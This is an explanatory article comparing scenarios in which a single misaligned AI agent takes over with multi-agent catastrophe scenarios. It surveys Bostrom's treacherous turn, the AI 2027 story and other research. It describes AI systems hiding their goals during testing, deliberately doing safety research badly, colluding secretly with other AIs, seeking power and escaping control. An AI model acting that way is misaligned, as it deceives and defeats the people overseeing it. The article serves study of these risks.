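# Scenarios of a single powerful AI agent: how experts judge their probability and impact

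## What the single-agent scenario is and why its probability is disputed

The single-agent scenario is a possible future in which one artificial intelligence (AI) system, acting on its own goals, gains enough power to cause a catastrophe. The best-known version appears in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that far outperform people. In rough outline, AI systems come to drive trucks and fly military drones over some decades. They cause accidents at first but fewer over time, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. One research group then builds a system with general intelligence and tests it in a sandbox, a computing environment with no route to the outside world. The system cooperates more reliably as the researchers make it more capable, so they let it out. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it begins to rearrange the world to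 suit its own goals.

Bostrom calls this change of behaviour the treacherous turn, and it can happen without malice. Suppose the system's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can only do that by giving good answers and earning money. Once it is far more capable, it might find that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain achieves the goal more fully, and it might hide the idea until the sponsor can no longer refuse. The system could even malfunction in some reassuring way and let the engineers scrap it, if that led them to trust a successor with similar goals.

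### The terms

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues goals by planning and acting over many steps with little human direction. In *AI in 2026*, the journalist Harsh Shivam contrasts an agent with a chatbot. A chatbot can explain how to book a flight, while an agent searches for flights, compares them, fills in the passenger's details and completes the booking once the user approves.

An agent is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that differ from those its developers or users intended. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) uses the word more narrowly, calling an unstoppable AI system misaligned only if humanity could not survive its deployment. This definition excludes a system that would leave people alive but powerless, even though such a system would be misaligned in the ordinary sense.

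*Power-seeking* means acquiring resources, influence or freedom from correction because these help with almost any goal. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, borrow an example from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in which an AI system manages the electricity supply of two towns. The system could do its job better by diverting power from a third town or breaking into outside computers for extra processing capacity. Unless its designers rule these steps out, it may take them even though nobody told it to gain anything for itself.

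*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. By one definition, a fast takeoff lasts days or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom reserved "slow" for decades or centuries and called a takeoff of months or years moderate. One expert may therefore call a five-year takeoff slow while another calls it moderate, so comparing their estimates requires checking the time spans they mean.

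*Diffusion* is how widely advanced AI has spread among people and organizations. Diffusion is centralized if one project has advanced AI, multipolar if a few rivals do, and decentralized if almost anyone can get it. This matters because an agent faces less opposition if it has no rivals of similar strength. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to overcome all opposition, human and artificial, a *decisive strategic advantage*.

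Writers on the subject worry most about an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Critch and Krueger consider only extinction, because they think people can more easily agree on what it is and that it is bad. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a consistent expert cannot give it a higher probability than existential catastrophe as a whole.

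The *probabilities* of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100 percent. This rule does not apply to *likelihood ratings*, which are positions on a scale from unlikely to likely. Kilian and colleagues asked respondents to rate each condition independently, and the average ratings for the three kinds of diffusion were 66 for multipolar, 49 for decentralized and 38 for centralized, which add up to 153. Respondents thus rated centralized AI as less likely than the alternatives, but this does not mean they gave it a 38 percent chance. Kilian and colleagues nevertheless write "38 percent" in places. *Impact* is how bad the outcome would be if the scenario occurred, so a future can have a very low probability and a very high impact.

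### How the idea developed

The fear that machines will take control is older than the idea that a single machine will. Critch and Krueger quote a 1951 lecture in which the computer scientist Alan Turing expected machines to surpass human abilities and eventually take control. Turing was describing multiple machines, which he imagined sharpening their wits by talking to each other.

The statistician I. J. Good brought the idea of a single powerful machine to the fore in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He considered a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within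 the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his sayings, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. That forecast failed, which is worth remembering when considering newer ones. Good believed that human survival depended on building the machine early, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, so he was not mainly raising an alarm.

Good's argument explains how a machine might become very capable very quickly, but not why it would do harm. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008). He argued that even an AI system with harmless goals could do harm. Whatever its goal, a sufficiently advanced system will tend to improve itself, prevent others from changing its goals, protect itself from damage and acquire resources, since each of these makes success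 more likely. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". That qualification allows for careful design to counteract them, and much of the later disagreement is about how far it can.

Bostrom combined the two arguments. Rapid self-improvement could carry one project far ahead of its rivals, and the drives would give its AI system a reason to use the lead. Critics noticed at once that the weak point was the size of the lead. When KatjaGrace (2014) raised the question of decisive strategic advantage with an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*, one reader cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as a precedent, because in each case a few hundred men with better technology had defeated millions. Others objected that disease and large numbers of local allies had also helped the Spaniards. Years later, Daniel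 Kokotajlo replied in the same thread that an AI system could have allies too. It might advise one human faction in a war and be in charge by the end.

In that discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered a team with a billion-dollar budget that suddenly becomes a thousand times more productive. He argued that it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Even a ten-thousandfold gain would leave it with a modest fraction of world output, and governments might well use force to seize the assets of a firm that grew so conspicuously rich. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, particularly if they took the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such changes.

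Much of the dispute is about that condition. A single dominant agent is fairly easy to believe in if takeoff lasts days, but anyone who expects it to last ten years has to explain why rivals, customers and governments would not prevent one agent from becoming dominant in that time.

From about 2019 the literature turned towards futures with many AI systems, in work by Christiano, the engineer Eric Drexler and others. In 2020, Critch and Krueger argued that an existential catastrophe need not be caused by a single system, and that a single powerful system would probably not remain the only one for long, because its makers could sell copies and competitors would try to reproduce it. Kilian and colleagues saw the same shift in papers from the three years before their study, and reported that their respondents were uncertain about the powerful single agent.

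It is reasonable to be uncertain about the scenario's probability, because it has never happened and sandbox tests are weaker evidence than they look. As an invented example, if one advanced system in ten would turn on its makers, a safe system passes its sandbox tests 99 times in 100, and a deceptive one passes 95 times in 100, then a pass lowers the chance that the system is deceptive only from 10 percent to about 9.6 percent. The change is small because, in Bostrom's story, both kinds of system behave well during testing. A sceptic can fairly complain that no reassuring result would refute such a hypothesis. But other observations do bear on it, including how quickly capabilities grow and how soon rivals match the leader.

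### Why the estimate matters

Money and attention for AI safety are limited, and the two kinds of future require different work. Critch and Krueger found that most technical research on catastrophic risk had dealt with one person delegating a task to one AI system. Researchers in this area try to understand what the system will do, instruct it properly and keep the ability to shut it down. This focus is right if a lone misaligned agent is the main danger.

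If the danger comes from many agents, making each one obey its owner may not be enough, because their interactions can still cause damage. The stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, for example, arose from trading algorithms that belonged to competing firms. Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view in which people coordinate their use of powerful AI by ordinary political means, much as governments signed a treaty to protect the ozone layer 14 years after scientists discovered the threat. On the pessimistic view, coordination would fail unless researchers had prepared technical solutions beforehand. Critch and Krueger do not choose between these forecasts, but they recommend preparing.

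Whom to regulate depends partly on whether the harm is expected to come from one agent or many. A lone agent would most likely come from one of the few developers able to build the strongest systems, which is a reason to require tests before release and tight security at those firms. Harm from many agents would also involve the businesses that use them, so rules on liability and on how agents interact would matter more. Some measures could reduce one risk while increasing the other. For example, gathering all advanced development into one supervised project would simplify oversight and reduce the number of interacting systems, but it would also create the centralized conditions in which a single agent has no rivals.

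Emergency planners also have to choose between preparing for one agent and preparing for many. The plan against one agent is to find it and switch it off. A treacherous turn would leave very little time for this, so planners have to do most of the work before release. Many agents controlled by different people have no common off switch. Critch and Krueger give the example of the internet, which has no owner and which nobody could easily shut down by legitimate means. Businesses already face a small version of this problem. Arvind Parthasarathi, who runs CYGNVS, told IT Brew in *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* that some AI incidents go "from zero to max in 90 minutes", and he advises organizations to assume that no one person will clearly be at fault.

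### AI agents in late 2026

By the end of 2026 AI agents were ordinary commercial products. They can operate a computer, open files, browse the web and remember earlier tasks, and they are used mainly to write software, according to Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses*. Some organizations have thousands of them, IT Brew reports. The most informative figures are estimates by OpenAI, a leading developer, of its own agents' performance. In October they completed 46 percent of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, with no human intervention, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. In March the figures had been 23 and 13 percent. The agents still completed only 25 percent of the work of writing software to run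 and serve AI models, their apparently finished work often contained serious mistakes, and people continued to direct the research. No system is known to have the kind of lead Bostrom describes, which would let it overcome all opposition. But the success rate on the longer assignments more than doubled in seven months, so an expert who formed a view of AI agents at the start of the year was relying on outdated evidence by the end of it.

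Anyone who estimates the single-agent scenario, or judges someone else's estimate, has to work out what must be true for one agent to gain that much power, and how likely and how bad experts think that would be. They also have to compare its likelihood and severity with those of the harm that many agents could do together.

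## Stating what the scenario requires

Estimating the probability of a scenario requires knowing which parts of it have to come true. The sandbox in Bostrom's version, for example, is not essential, because the same catastrophe could begin with a system that had been on sale for months. The single-agent scenario requires six conditions: (1) an AI agent has broad capability; (2) it plans towards goals with an understanding of its own situation; (3) its goals are misaligned; (4) it gains a decisive strategic advantage over people and other AI systems; (5) human attempts to correct or stop it fail; and (6) the harm lasts. Each condition has a weaker version that people easily mistake for it.

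### What would meet each condition

An agent meets the condition of broad capability if it can match skilled people at everything a takeover would involve, such as research, hacking, persuasion and organizing factories. It does not have to be a superintelligence, which Bostrom defines in *Superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. But excelling at only one kind of work is not enough. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about the near future, describes an agent that knows more facts than any human and practically every programming language, yet does badly at video games it has not played before. Such an agent could score well on many tests and still not meet the condition.

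An agent meets the second condition if it chooses actions for their long-term effects and takes into account that it is an AI system whose developers monitor it and can retrain it. An agent that books a flight also plans, but only within the task, and it does not need to know who could switch it off. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, points out that the agent only has to be competent enough to carry out plans that end in a catastrophe, even if it does not intend one.

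A system can behave badly without having misaligned goals. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the 2027 story, described several stages of misalignment in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). At first the system tells researchers what sounds good, because training rewarded that. Later it has goals that its developers do not want, and finally it thinks about how to deceive them. Developers might train away the flattery of the first stage. Condition 3 requires at least the second stage. A useful test is whether the system would keep its goals after fully understanding what its developers had meant.

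People weaken the fourth condition most often. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines the term as superiority sufficient for complete world domination, so a lead over rivals is not enough. How much superiority this takes depends on the opposition. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. The power to kill millions is not enough either, because domination may be much harder than destruction. The dominant party may have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

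In KatjaGrace's reading group, one reader proposed a historical test case: the United States just after the Second World War, which could have dropped its few atomic bombs on Soviet cities and then quickly built more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. KatjaGrace thought the example plausible for the country as a whole, but noted that a small group inside it would have struggled to take over the world that way. An AI agent starts out in the small group's position, because although its developer and country may have a huge lead, the agent still has to gain control of that lead.

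A claim that some agent could get this far needs to describe a route. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by pimpale, lists questions to ask about such a route: what technology and materials it requires, who could use it, how long they would need control of the AI system, and what could counter it. For example, a cyberweapon needs only a computer, while a bioweapon needs a laboratory and a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium.

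Bostrom uses a separate term, *singleton*, for a world order with only one effective decision-making agency at the highest level. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage could form a singleton, but might not. A singleton also doesn't have to be harmful. One member of the reading group observed that it might hold ultimate power and use it only to prevent murder or the destruction of society. An expert can therefore expect one AI system to end up in charge without expecting a catastrophe.

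The fifth condition partly overlaps with the fourth, because human attempts to stop an agent fail by definition once it can overcome all opposition. Condition 5 therefore concerns the time before that point. It holds if people try to correct the agent and fail, or if they wait until it is too late. The failure of one safeguard does not meet the condition, because another may work. People may also have the authority to shut a system down without being able to do it. Chin compares an AI takeover to the Chilean coup of September 1973. President Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its share of the congressional vote to 44 percent six months earlier, yet he could do little to prevent the military from turning against him. The comparison is imperfect, since Chile's officers already had an army and an AI agent would have to acquire something equivalent.

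The last condition is that the agent's victory leads to harm that people cannot undo. Chin counts several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as a catastrophe. Humanity could recover from some catastrophes of that size, so "catastrophic" is a weaker word than "existential". Extinction would count as lasting harm, but it is not the only kind. Bostrom compares humanity's position under a superintelligence with that of gorillas, which still exist but whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves.

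### Bostrom's argument and the objections to it

Bostrom's main argument assumes that a superintelligence exists and has formed a singleton (conditions 1 and 4), though he defends both conditions elsewhere in the book. The remaining steps explain why the result would probably be bad. A reader who shares Christiano's doubts about a sudden lead can therefore accept those steps and still find the scenario improbable.

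Bostrom begins with what he calls the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent's intelligence and its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, can vary independently. A brilliant system could in principle want only to count grains of sand. So nobody can assume a superintelligence will share human values just because it is intelligent.

The best objection is that a goal can be possible but still very unlikely. Developers train systems on human writing and reward the conduct they want, which ought to make humane goals far more likely than sand-counting. The usual reply is that training rewards whatever looks right to the evaluator. Kokotajlo and colleagues give honesty as an example. Outside a fairly narrow range of checkable claims, the training process cannot distinguish honest statements from those that only appear honest, so it can reward both. This reply plausibly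 explains how goals could go wrong, but not how often they would. Lifland told AXRP that he is "generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well", and that his team had no forecast for alignment comparable to its forecasts for capability.

The next requirement is *instrumental convergence*, Omohundro's point that the same means help with almost any goal, even counting sand. If the agent is also far stronger than people, their needs become an obstacle to its goal.

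But even if power is useful, robbery may not be the best way to get it. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, put to Lifland an argument by an earlier guest, Guive Assadi, about a world in which many AI systems trade with one another. Each system would expect better ones to come along later. If today's systems killed people and took their property, later systems might do the same to them, so today's systems have a reason to uphold property rights, including those of humans. Lifland replied that intelligence has limits, so systems would eventually stop expecting better successors. Filan answered that reaching those limits might take a very long time. The objection is strong while rivals exist or may appear, but much weaker against a singleton, which could prevent anyone from building its replacement. This step of Bostrom's argument therefore depends heavily on condition 4.

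The last step in the argument is the treacherous turn, in which a misaligned system behaves well until it is strong. If a system would do this, its good behaviour during testing is poor evidence that its goals are good.

A critic can answer that capability tends to grow in stages, so clumsier systems should try to deceive their developers and get caught before one succeeds, which would serve as a warning. The reply is that a warning helps only if people find it convincing and act on it. In the 2027 story the developers do catch their system, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is two months behind, so they carry on. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the outcome depend less on the system's skill at deception than on how much pressure its developers are under. An expert who expects more patient developers should therefore give condition 5 a lower probability.

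### Three versions of the story

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds Agent-4, a system better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 likes succeeding at tasks and advancing AI, and it treats its developers' rules as an annoying constraint. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Agent-3, an older system that helps to monitor it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as though Agent-4 had been using its intelligence to do that work badly. Human researchers raise the alarm, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

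The successor, Agent-5, becomes the trusted adviser of most senior officials and makes a secret deal with a misaligned Chinese system. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace both systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1, but it serves the goals of the two systems it replaces. Consensus-1 has no rival, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In an alternative ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers cut the links between copies of Agent-4, question them separately until their lies contradict one another, and shut the system down.

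Agent-4 never tries to escape. Lifland told AXRP that an escaped system would have access to few of the world's AI chips, so systems inside the leading companies would soon overtake it. By staying, it can take over the company and then, through it, the government. For a long time this gives it influence without a decisive strategic advantage. People lose the will to stop the agent before they lose the ability. In December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people "could still likely 'pull the plug'". Kokotajlo and colleagues nevertheless call this probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

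The third version comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They make their case in the first part and tell an illustrative story in the second, according to a review on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander. In the story, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company named Galvanic finishes training a reasoning model called Sable. Sable can remember what it has learned, and it performs better the more machines it runs on at once. It escapes, expands, and eventually causes human extinction.

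| Condition | Bostrom | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Broad capability | Takes it as a premise of the main argument and defends it separately | Argue for it with forecasts of computing power and research speed | Assert it in the story by giving Sable new abilities |
| 2. Planning and self-understanding | Assumes it; the treacherous turn depends on it | Describe how it develops as companies train agents on longer tasks | Assert it in the story |
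| 3. Misaligned goals | Argues that intelligence does not guarantee humane goals | Explain how training could cause it, but started from this view | Argue that current methods do not produce the intended goals |
| 4. Decisive strategic advantage | Argues that the first superintelligence might gain it | Assume one leading company, then remove the last rival by a deal | Assert it in the story; give realism as one reason for having a single leading system |
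| 5. Failure of human attempts | Argues that a weak system would hide its goals | Argue for it from competition with China | Argue that more care would only delay the failure |
| 6. Lasting harm | Argues for it from the usefulness of resources and control | Assert extinction, about which they are unsure | Assert extinction, as their best guess at what is physically possible |

*AI 2027* makes condition 3 look better supported than it was. Lifland said that misalignment was the team's median view when it started work, and that such views are hard to change. The team listed the goals an AI system might have and chose among them, but it did not derive the probability of misalignment from a model.

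All three versions are weakest on the part of condition 4 about other AI systems. Kokotajlo and colleagues put one company clearly ahead because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they started writing in early 2024. Lifland said they now think a close race is more likely, although he suspects that small leads would matter more as AI systems became very capable. Even in the story, the final agent, Consensus-1, is a merger of two. Lifland conceded that it is "technically one AI" but may function as two.

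Yudkowsky and Soares limited their story to one system as smart as Sable "in part because it's realistic", according to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their thesis does not depend on that limit. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the same site, they sketch a future in which life is mostly fine until the day when coordinated AI systems could cut humanity out if they tried. Showing that Sable would have had rivals would therefore weaken the story without refuting the thesis, and an expert can agree with the book without assigning a high probability to the single-agent scenario.

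They treat condition 5 in a similar way. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they accept that governments could make DNA laboratories screen for dangerous orders and could greatly improve the security of the internet. But they think extra time helps only if humanity uses it to change course. They argue in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* that as long as nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the right goals, a more careful company would merely fail later. So their confidence in condition 5 depends almost entirely on condition 3. If researchers could use the extra time to learn how to set goals reliably, the delay might save people.

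According to Lawfare's review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The second is hard to assess because, as Chin observes, people who argue for a sudden takeover rarely explain how it would physically lead to extinction. *AI 2027* is an exception. Its agents direct people to build factories, the factories build robots, and two years pass before the machines no longer need people. This is specific enough for a sceptic to ask at what point in those two years someone would have intervened.

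### How the wording changes the probability

A story becomes less probable with every detail its author adds, even though the details make it easier to believe. Lifland recalled that his team gave perhaps a 10 or 20 percent probability to the particular goals it chose for its AI system. Many other goals would be just as dangerous, so this doesn't mean the system would otherwise be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise describe Sable's path as an arbitrary choice among many that lead to the same end. They made it slower than they needed to. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say that Galvanic could plausibly have told Sable to improve itself and got a superintelligence almost at once.

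A forecast that leaves out everything unlikely is also unrealistic. Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step will never include it, even though it has about a 67 percent chance of happening at least once in three years.

The wording of conditions 4 and 6 affects an estimate most. Condition 4 excludes an agent that starts a deadly pandemic and perishes in the collapse that follows, because it dominates nothing. Without this condition, the estimate covers a broader event, which includes this case as well as every takeover. "Loss of control" is likewise broader than "extinction" as a description of how a takeover ends. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI system would kill everyone at less than 50 percent, partly because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. He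 added that many of the authors had been close to 50 percent when they wrote the story in which everyone dies.

An expert's answer can vary widely with what the scenario requires, even if the expert's beliefs stay the same. As an invented example, suppose an expert imagines 1,000 equally likely futures. In 40 of them a misaligned agent takes control permanently, and in 18 of those 40 it kills everyone. In another 25, a misaligned agent causes lasting catastrophe without ever gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The expert should answer 1.8 percent if the question is about takeover followed by extinction, 4 percent if it is about permanent loss of control to one agent, and 6.5 percent if it leaves out condition 4. The highest answer is more than three times the lowest.

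A usable question therefore specifies the agent, the advantage, the harm and a date. One example is "By the end of 2050, will a single AI system, acting on goals its developers did not intend, permanently take control of humanity's future, with neither people nor other AI systems able to stop it?" Under this wording, human extinction and survival in a position like that of gorillas count as the same outcome, so extinction alone needs a separate question.

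The scenario also excludes futures in which no system gets that far ahead. Steven Veld explored one with the team behind *AI 2027* in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*. He replaced the single leading company with a four-way race that includes three dominant American firms. In such a race, escape can look more attractive to a misaligned system, and in Veld's story one arranges for China to steal it.

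## Stating the alternatives in which many AI agents are involved

Anyone who proposes a multi-agent scenario has to explain how lasting harm could come about when no agent dominates the others, because neither a race between AI companies nor a world full of AI agents is in itself a catastrophe. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ in whether any agent has to be misaligned, whether any agent has to become dominant, and whether people lose control at a particular moment. The single-agent scenario requires an agent that is both misaligned and dominant, and people lose control no later than when it gains its decisive strategic advantage.

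### Powerful AI without a single powerful agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected that studies of very advanced AI usually picture it as a rational mind modelled on an idealized human decision-maker. He called his alternative *comprehensive AI services*. AI systems already provide services, such as translating a document. Developers create these services through research and development, which is itself a collection of tasks they can automate. The more of these tasks they automate, the faster they can produce new services, including ones that help with further research. Eventually the services together cover everything people can do, even if no single system does. Drexler's slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) summarize this as "Automated service development is general intelligence".

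Good imagined a machine that designs its own successor. In Drexler's model, AI also helps develop better AI, but through an industry of tools, none of which needs goals of its own. Agents can still exist in this model, and EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes Drexler's description of them as one class of product "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress".

The model, which is not a catastrophe scenario, challenges the assumption that broad capability requires a system that plans towards goals. Under the model, someone could still use the services to build one. Drexler also called the model partly prescriptive, and a recommendation is weak evidence of what companies will do. Four years later, he thought the model fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated. The spread of commercial agents since then shows that there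 is demand for systems that Drexler considered optional.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to agents. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform, and argue that it might first appear as a patchwork of agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills. In their example, a network of agents produces a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Agent A divides up the work and asks Agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures, Agent D writes code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines the results.

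Companies have a financial reason to build such networks, because the best model costs too much for most jobs and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. Shared communication standards let agents find and use one another's skills. If connecting agents becomes almost free, the network could grow very quickly. General capability could accumulate slowly, or it could appear suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, the program that decides which agent does what. The network might not need an orchestrator if agents could buy skills from each other. People could also be part of the network, doing physical work or narrow expert tasks while the agents set the objectives.

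A developer can test a single system before releasing it, but a patchwork of agents may have no developer and no release date. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the network for tasks that it routinely solves but no single agent could, and for stable clusters of closely connected agents.

Part of their case rests on the limits of individual agents in 2025, when most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. OpenAI's estimates for its own agents suggest that individual agents had improved considerably by late 2026. The argument about cost still holds, because a specialist can be cheaper than a capable generalist. But as individual agents come closer to doing everything, it becomes less likely that a patchwork of agents will reach that point first.

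### Failures that build up across many systems

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described two ways AI could end in disaster without one malicious system taking its creators by surprise. One comes from goals that are easy to measure. AI will help most with these goals because trial and error works well when people can quickly check the result. Police can count reported crimes, for example, but it is much harder to count the crimes they prevent. An AI system told to reduce reports might find that suppressing complaints works better than preventing crime. Companies might similarly raise their profits by manipulating customers and regulators.

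People would notice some of this and respond with better measures and new rules. But as the economy became more complicated, they would need AI systems to make these corrections, and those systems would also pursue something measurable. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Many people would sense that something was wrong, but for a while they would also be getting richer, and the systems would be good at making things look prosperous. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that people had lost control.

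The other failure Christiano describes comes from systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has a good reason to perform well, because people give more responsibility to systems that do. If developers favoured systems that seem honest, seeming honest would become the best way to gain influence. This is the treacherous turn again, but with many systems waiting in different organizations.

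At first these systems would do useful work. Now and then one would fail badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Such failures could serve as warnings, but if people became good at stopping the small ones, they might never see a medium-sized failure that persuaded them to act. Eventually society would depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. From then on, influence-seeking systems would have less reason to behave well. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might cause a few of them to misbehave, and the disruption would expose others to conditions their training had not prepared them for. People could also lose control without bloodshed, if military leaders gave an order one day and their automated forces ignored it.

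The same change in circumstances gives each system the same reason to defect, so they do not have to conspire. The most influential systems might restrain the others, since they would have the most to lose from a collapse. That seems plausible for a system in a secure position, but less so for one whose owner is about to replace it.

The probability of this failure depends heavily on how often training produces influence-seeking systems, which Christiano said he did not know. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas the intended goal is narrow. But developers change their systems gradually, so they might instil roughly the right goals before any system is sophisticated enough to seek influence successfully. He found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

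### Competition and gradual loss of control

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes the *production web*, a scenario driven mainly by competition. Rival technology firms sell software that can manage a company. Businesses that use it make faster and better deals, so the others have to adopt it or fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, and within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it difficult to prove in court that they are doing harm. By the time everyone realizes that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are too well defended and too important to shut down, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

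Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks and regulators trying harder to keep up, but the ending stays the same. He calls this kind of process *robust* and *agent-agnostic*, meaning that it continues no matter which agents carry out its steps. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. For the same reason, shutting down one company's AI system would not stop the production web. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as giving the agents better goals.

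The story does not fully explain why the companies would let people die. A company whose AI system faithfully served its shareholders could automate everything, join the web and still make sure that the shareholders had food and water. Perhaps the systems are misaligned, since Critch writes that their true objectives are opaque products of training. Or perhaps competition is so fierce that any company that spares resources for people loses to one that does not. An expert who finds both explanations unconvincing should consider the production web improbable.

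Critch also tells a version that takes little more than a year. Automated organizations trade in a new digital currency, win people over with free houses and cars, and start building factories that build more factories. Three of the organizations divide the Earth among themselves to avoid a conflict. In his *flash war*, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and have promised to retaliate massively against any attack. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened, and the resulting war kills everyone. Critch describes one version with automatic retaliation and another in which people have public orders to retaliate, and neither requires an agent with bad goals.

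*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that if current trends and incentives continue, people could permanently lose influence over the systems that run society, even without a sudden jump in AI capability or a hostile AI. For example, a government that raises its money by taxing wages has a practical reason to keep workers healthy and educated. If AI systems do the work and the government taxes their owners instead, that reason becomes weaker, even if every system does exactly what its owner asks.

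Chin describes one such path, in which AI becomes useful enough to spread through the economy and displaces people from paid work, so they can no longer afford what they need to survive. In Chin's account, these gradual losses weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Preventing harm would then largely mean managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, calls dangers of this type structural risks. They can arise without a system failure or a malicious user, the causes people usually look for. He includes harmful feedback loops among them. For example, an agency that relies on AI advice might dismiss the staff who could have checked it, and then have to rely on it even more.

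*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose their power. This assumption is a weak point, because mass unemployment could lead to strikes, new taxes or restrictive laws long before people lost the ability to bring them about. A defender can reply that any country that adopted such measures would fall behind the others. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether governments could act together, or whether one could act alone without falling too far behind.

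### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

These scenarios describe whole futures, which are difficult to test. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies the smaller failures that can occur whenever AI agents interact, based on the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate. It leaves out any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with one system, including misalignment itself.

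*Miscoordination* occurs when agents have the same goal but choose actions that do not fit together. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. In simulations, the two models failed to clear a path 31 times out of 40, while models without this training failed twice. Because the researchers chose incompatible rules, the experiment shows how much damage a clash can do, but not how often clashes would occur in real traffic.

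*Conflict* occurs when agents have different but overlapping goals and miss an outcome that would have made some of them better off and none worse off. This definition includes wars and overfishing. In a test called GovSim, 15 language models had to share fish in a lake, grazing land or a limited capacity for pollution. Even the most advanced models avoided a collapse only 54 percent of the time. When one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentage is probably a poor guide to current agents, but the incentive to take too much does not depend on the model.

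*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want. In 2017, many German petrol stations began using software to set their prices. Economists later found that the software had raised profit margins by 28 percent in markets with two competing stations, and by 9 percent across all markets with competition. This strongly suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut each other, although nobody observed an agreement. This is the only one of the three examples from outside a laboratory.

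More capable agents should be better at communicating, so miscoordination will probably become less common. Conflict and collusion could become worse, because they come from the agents' goals rather than a lack of skill. An expert who expects rapid progress should not assume that it will solve these two problems.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, which can contribute to more than one kind of failure.

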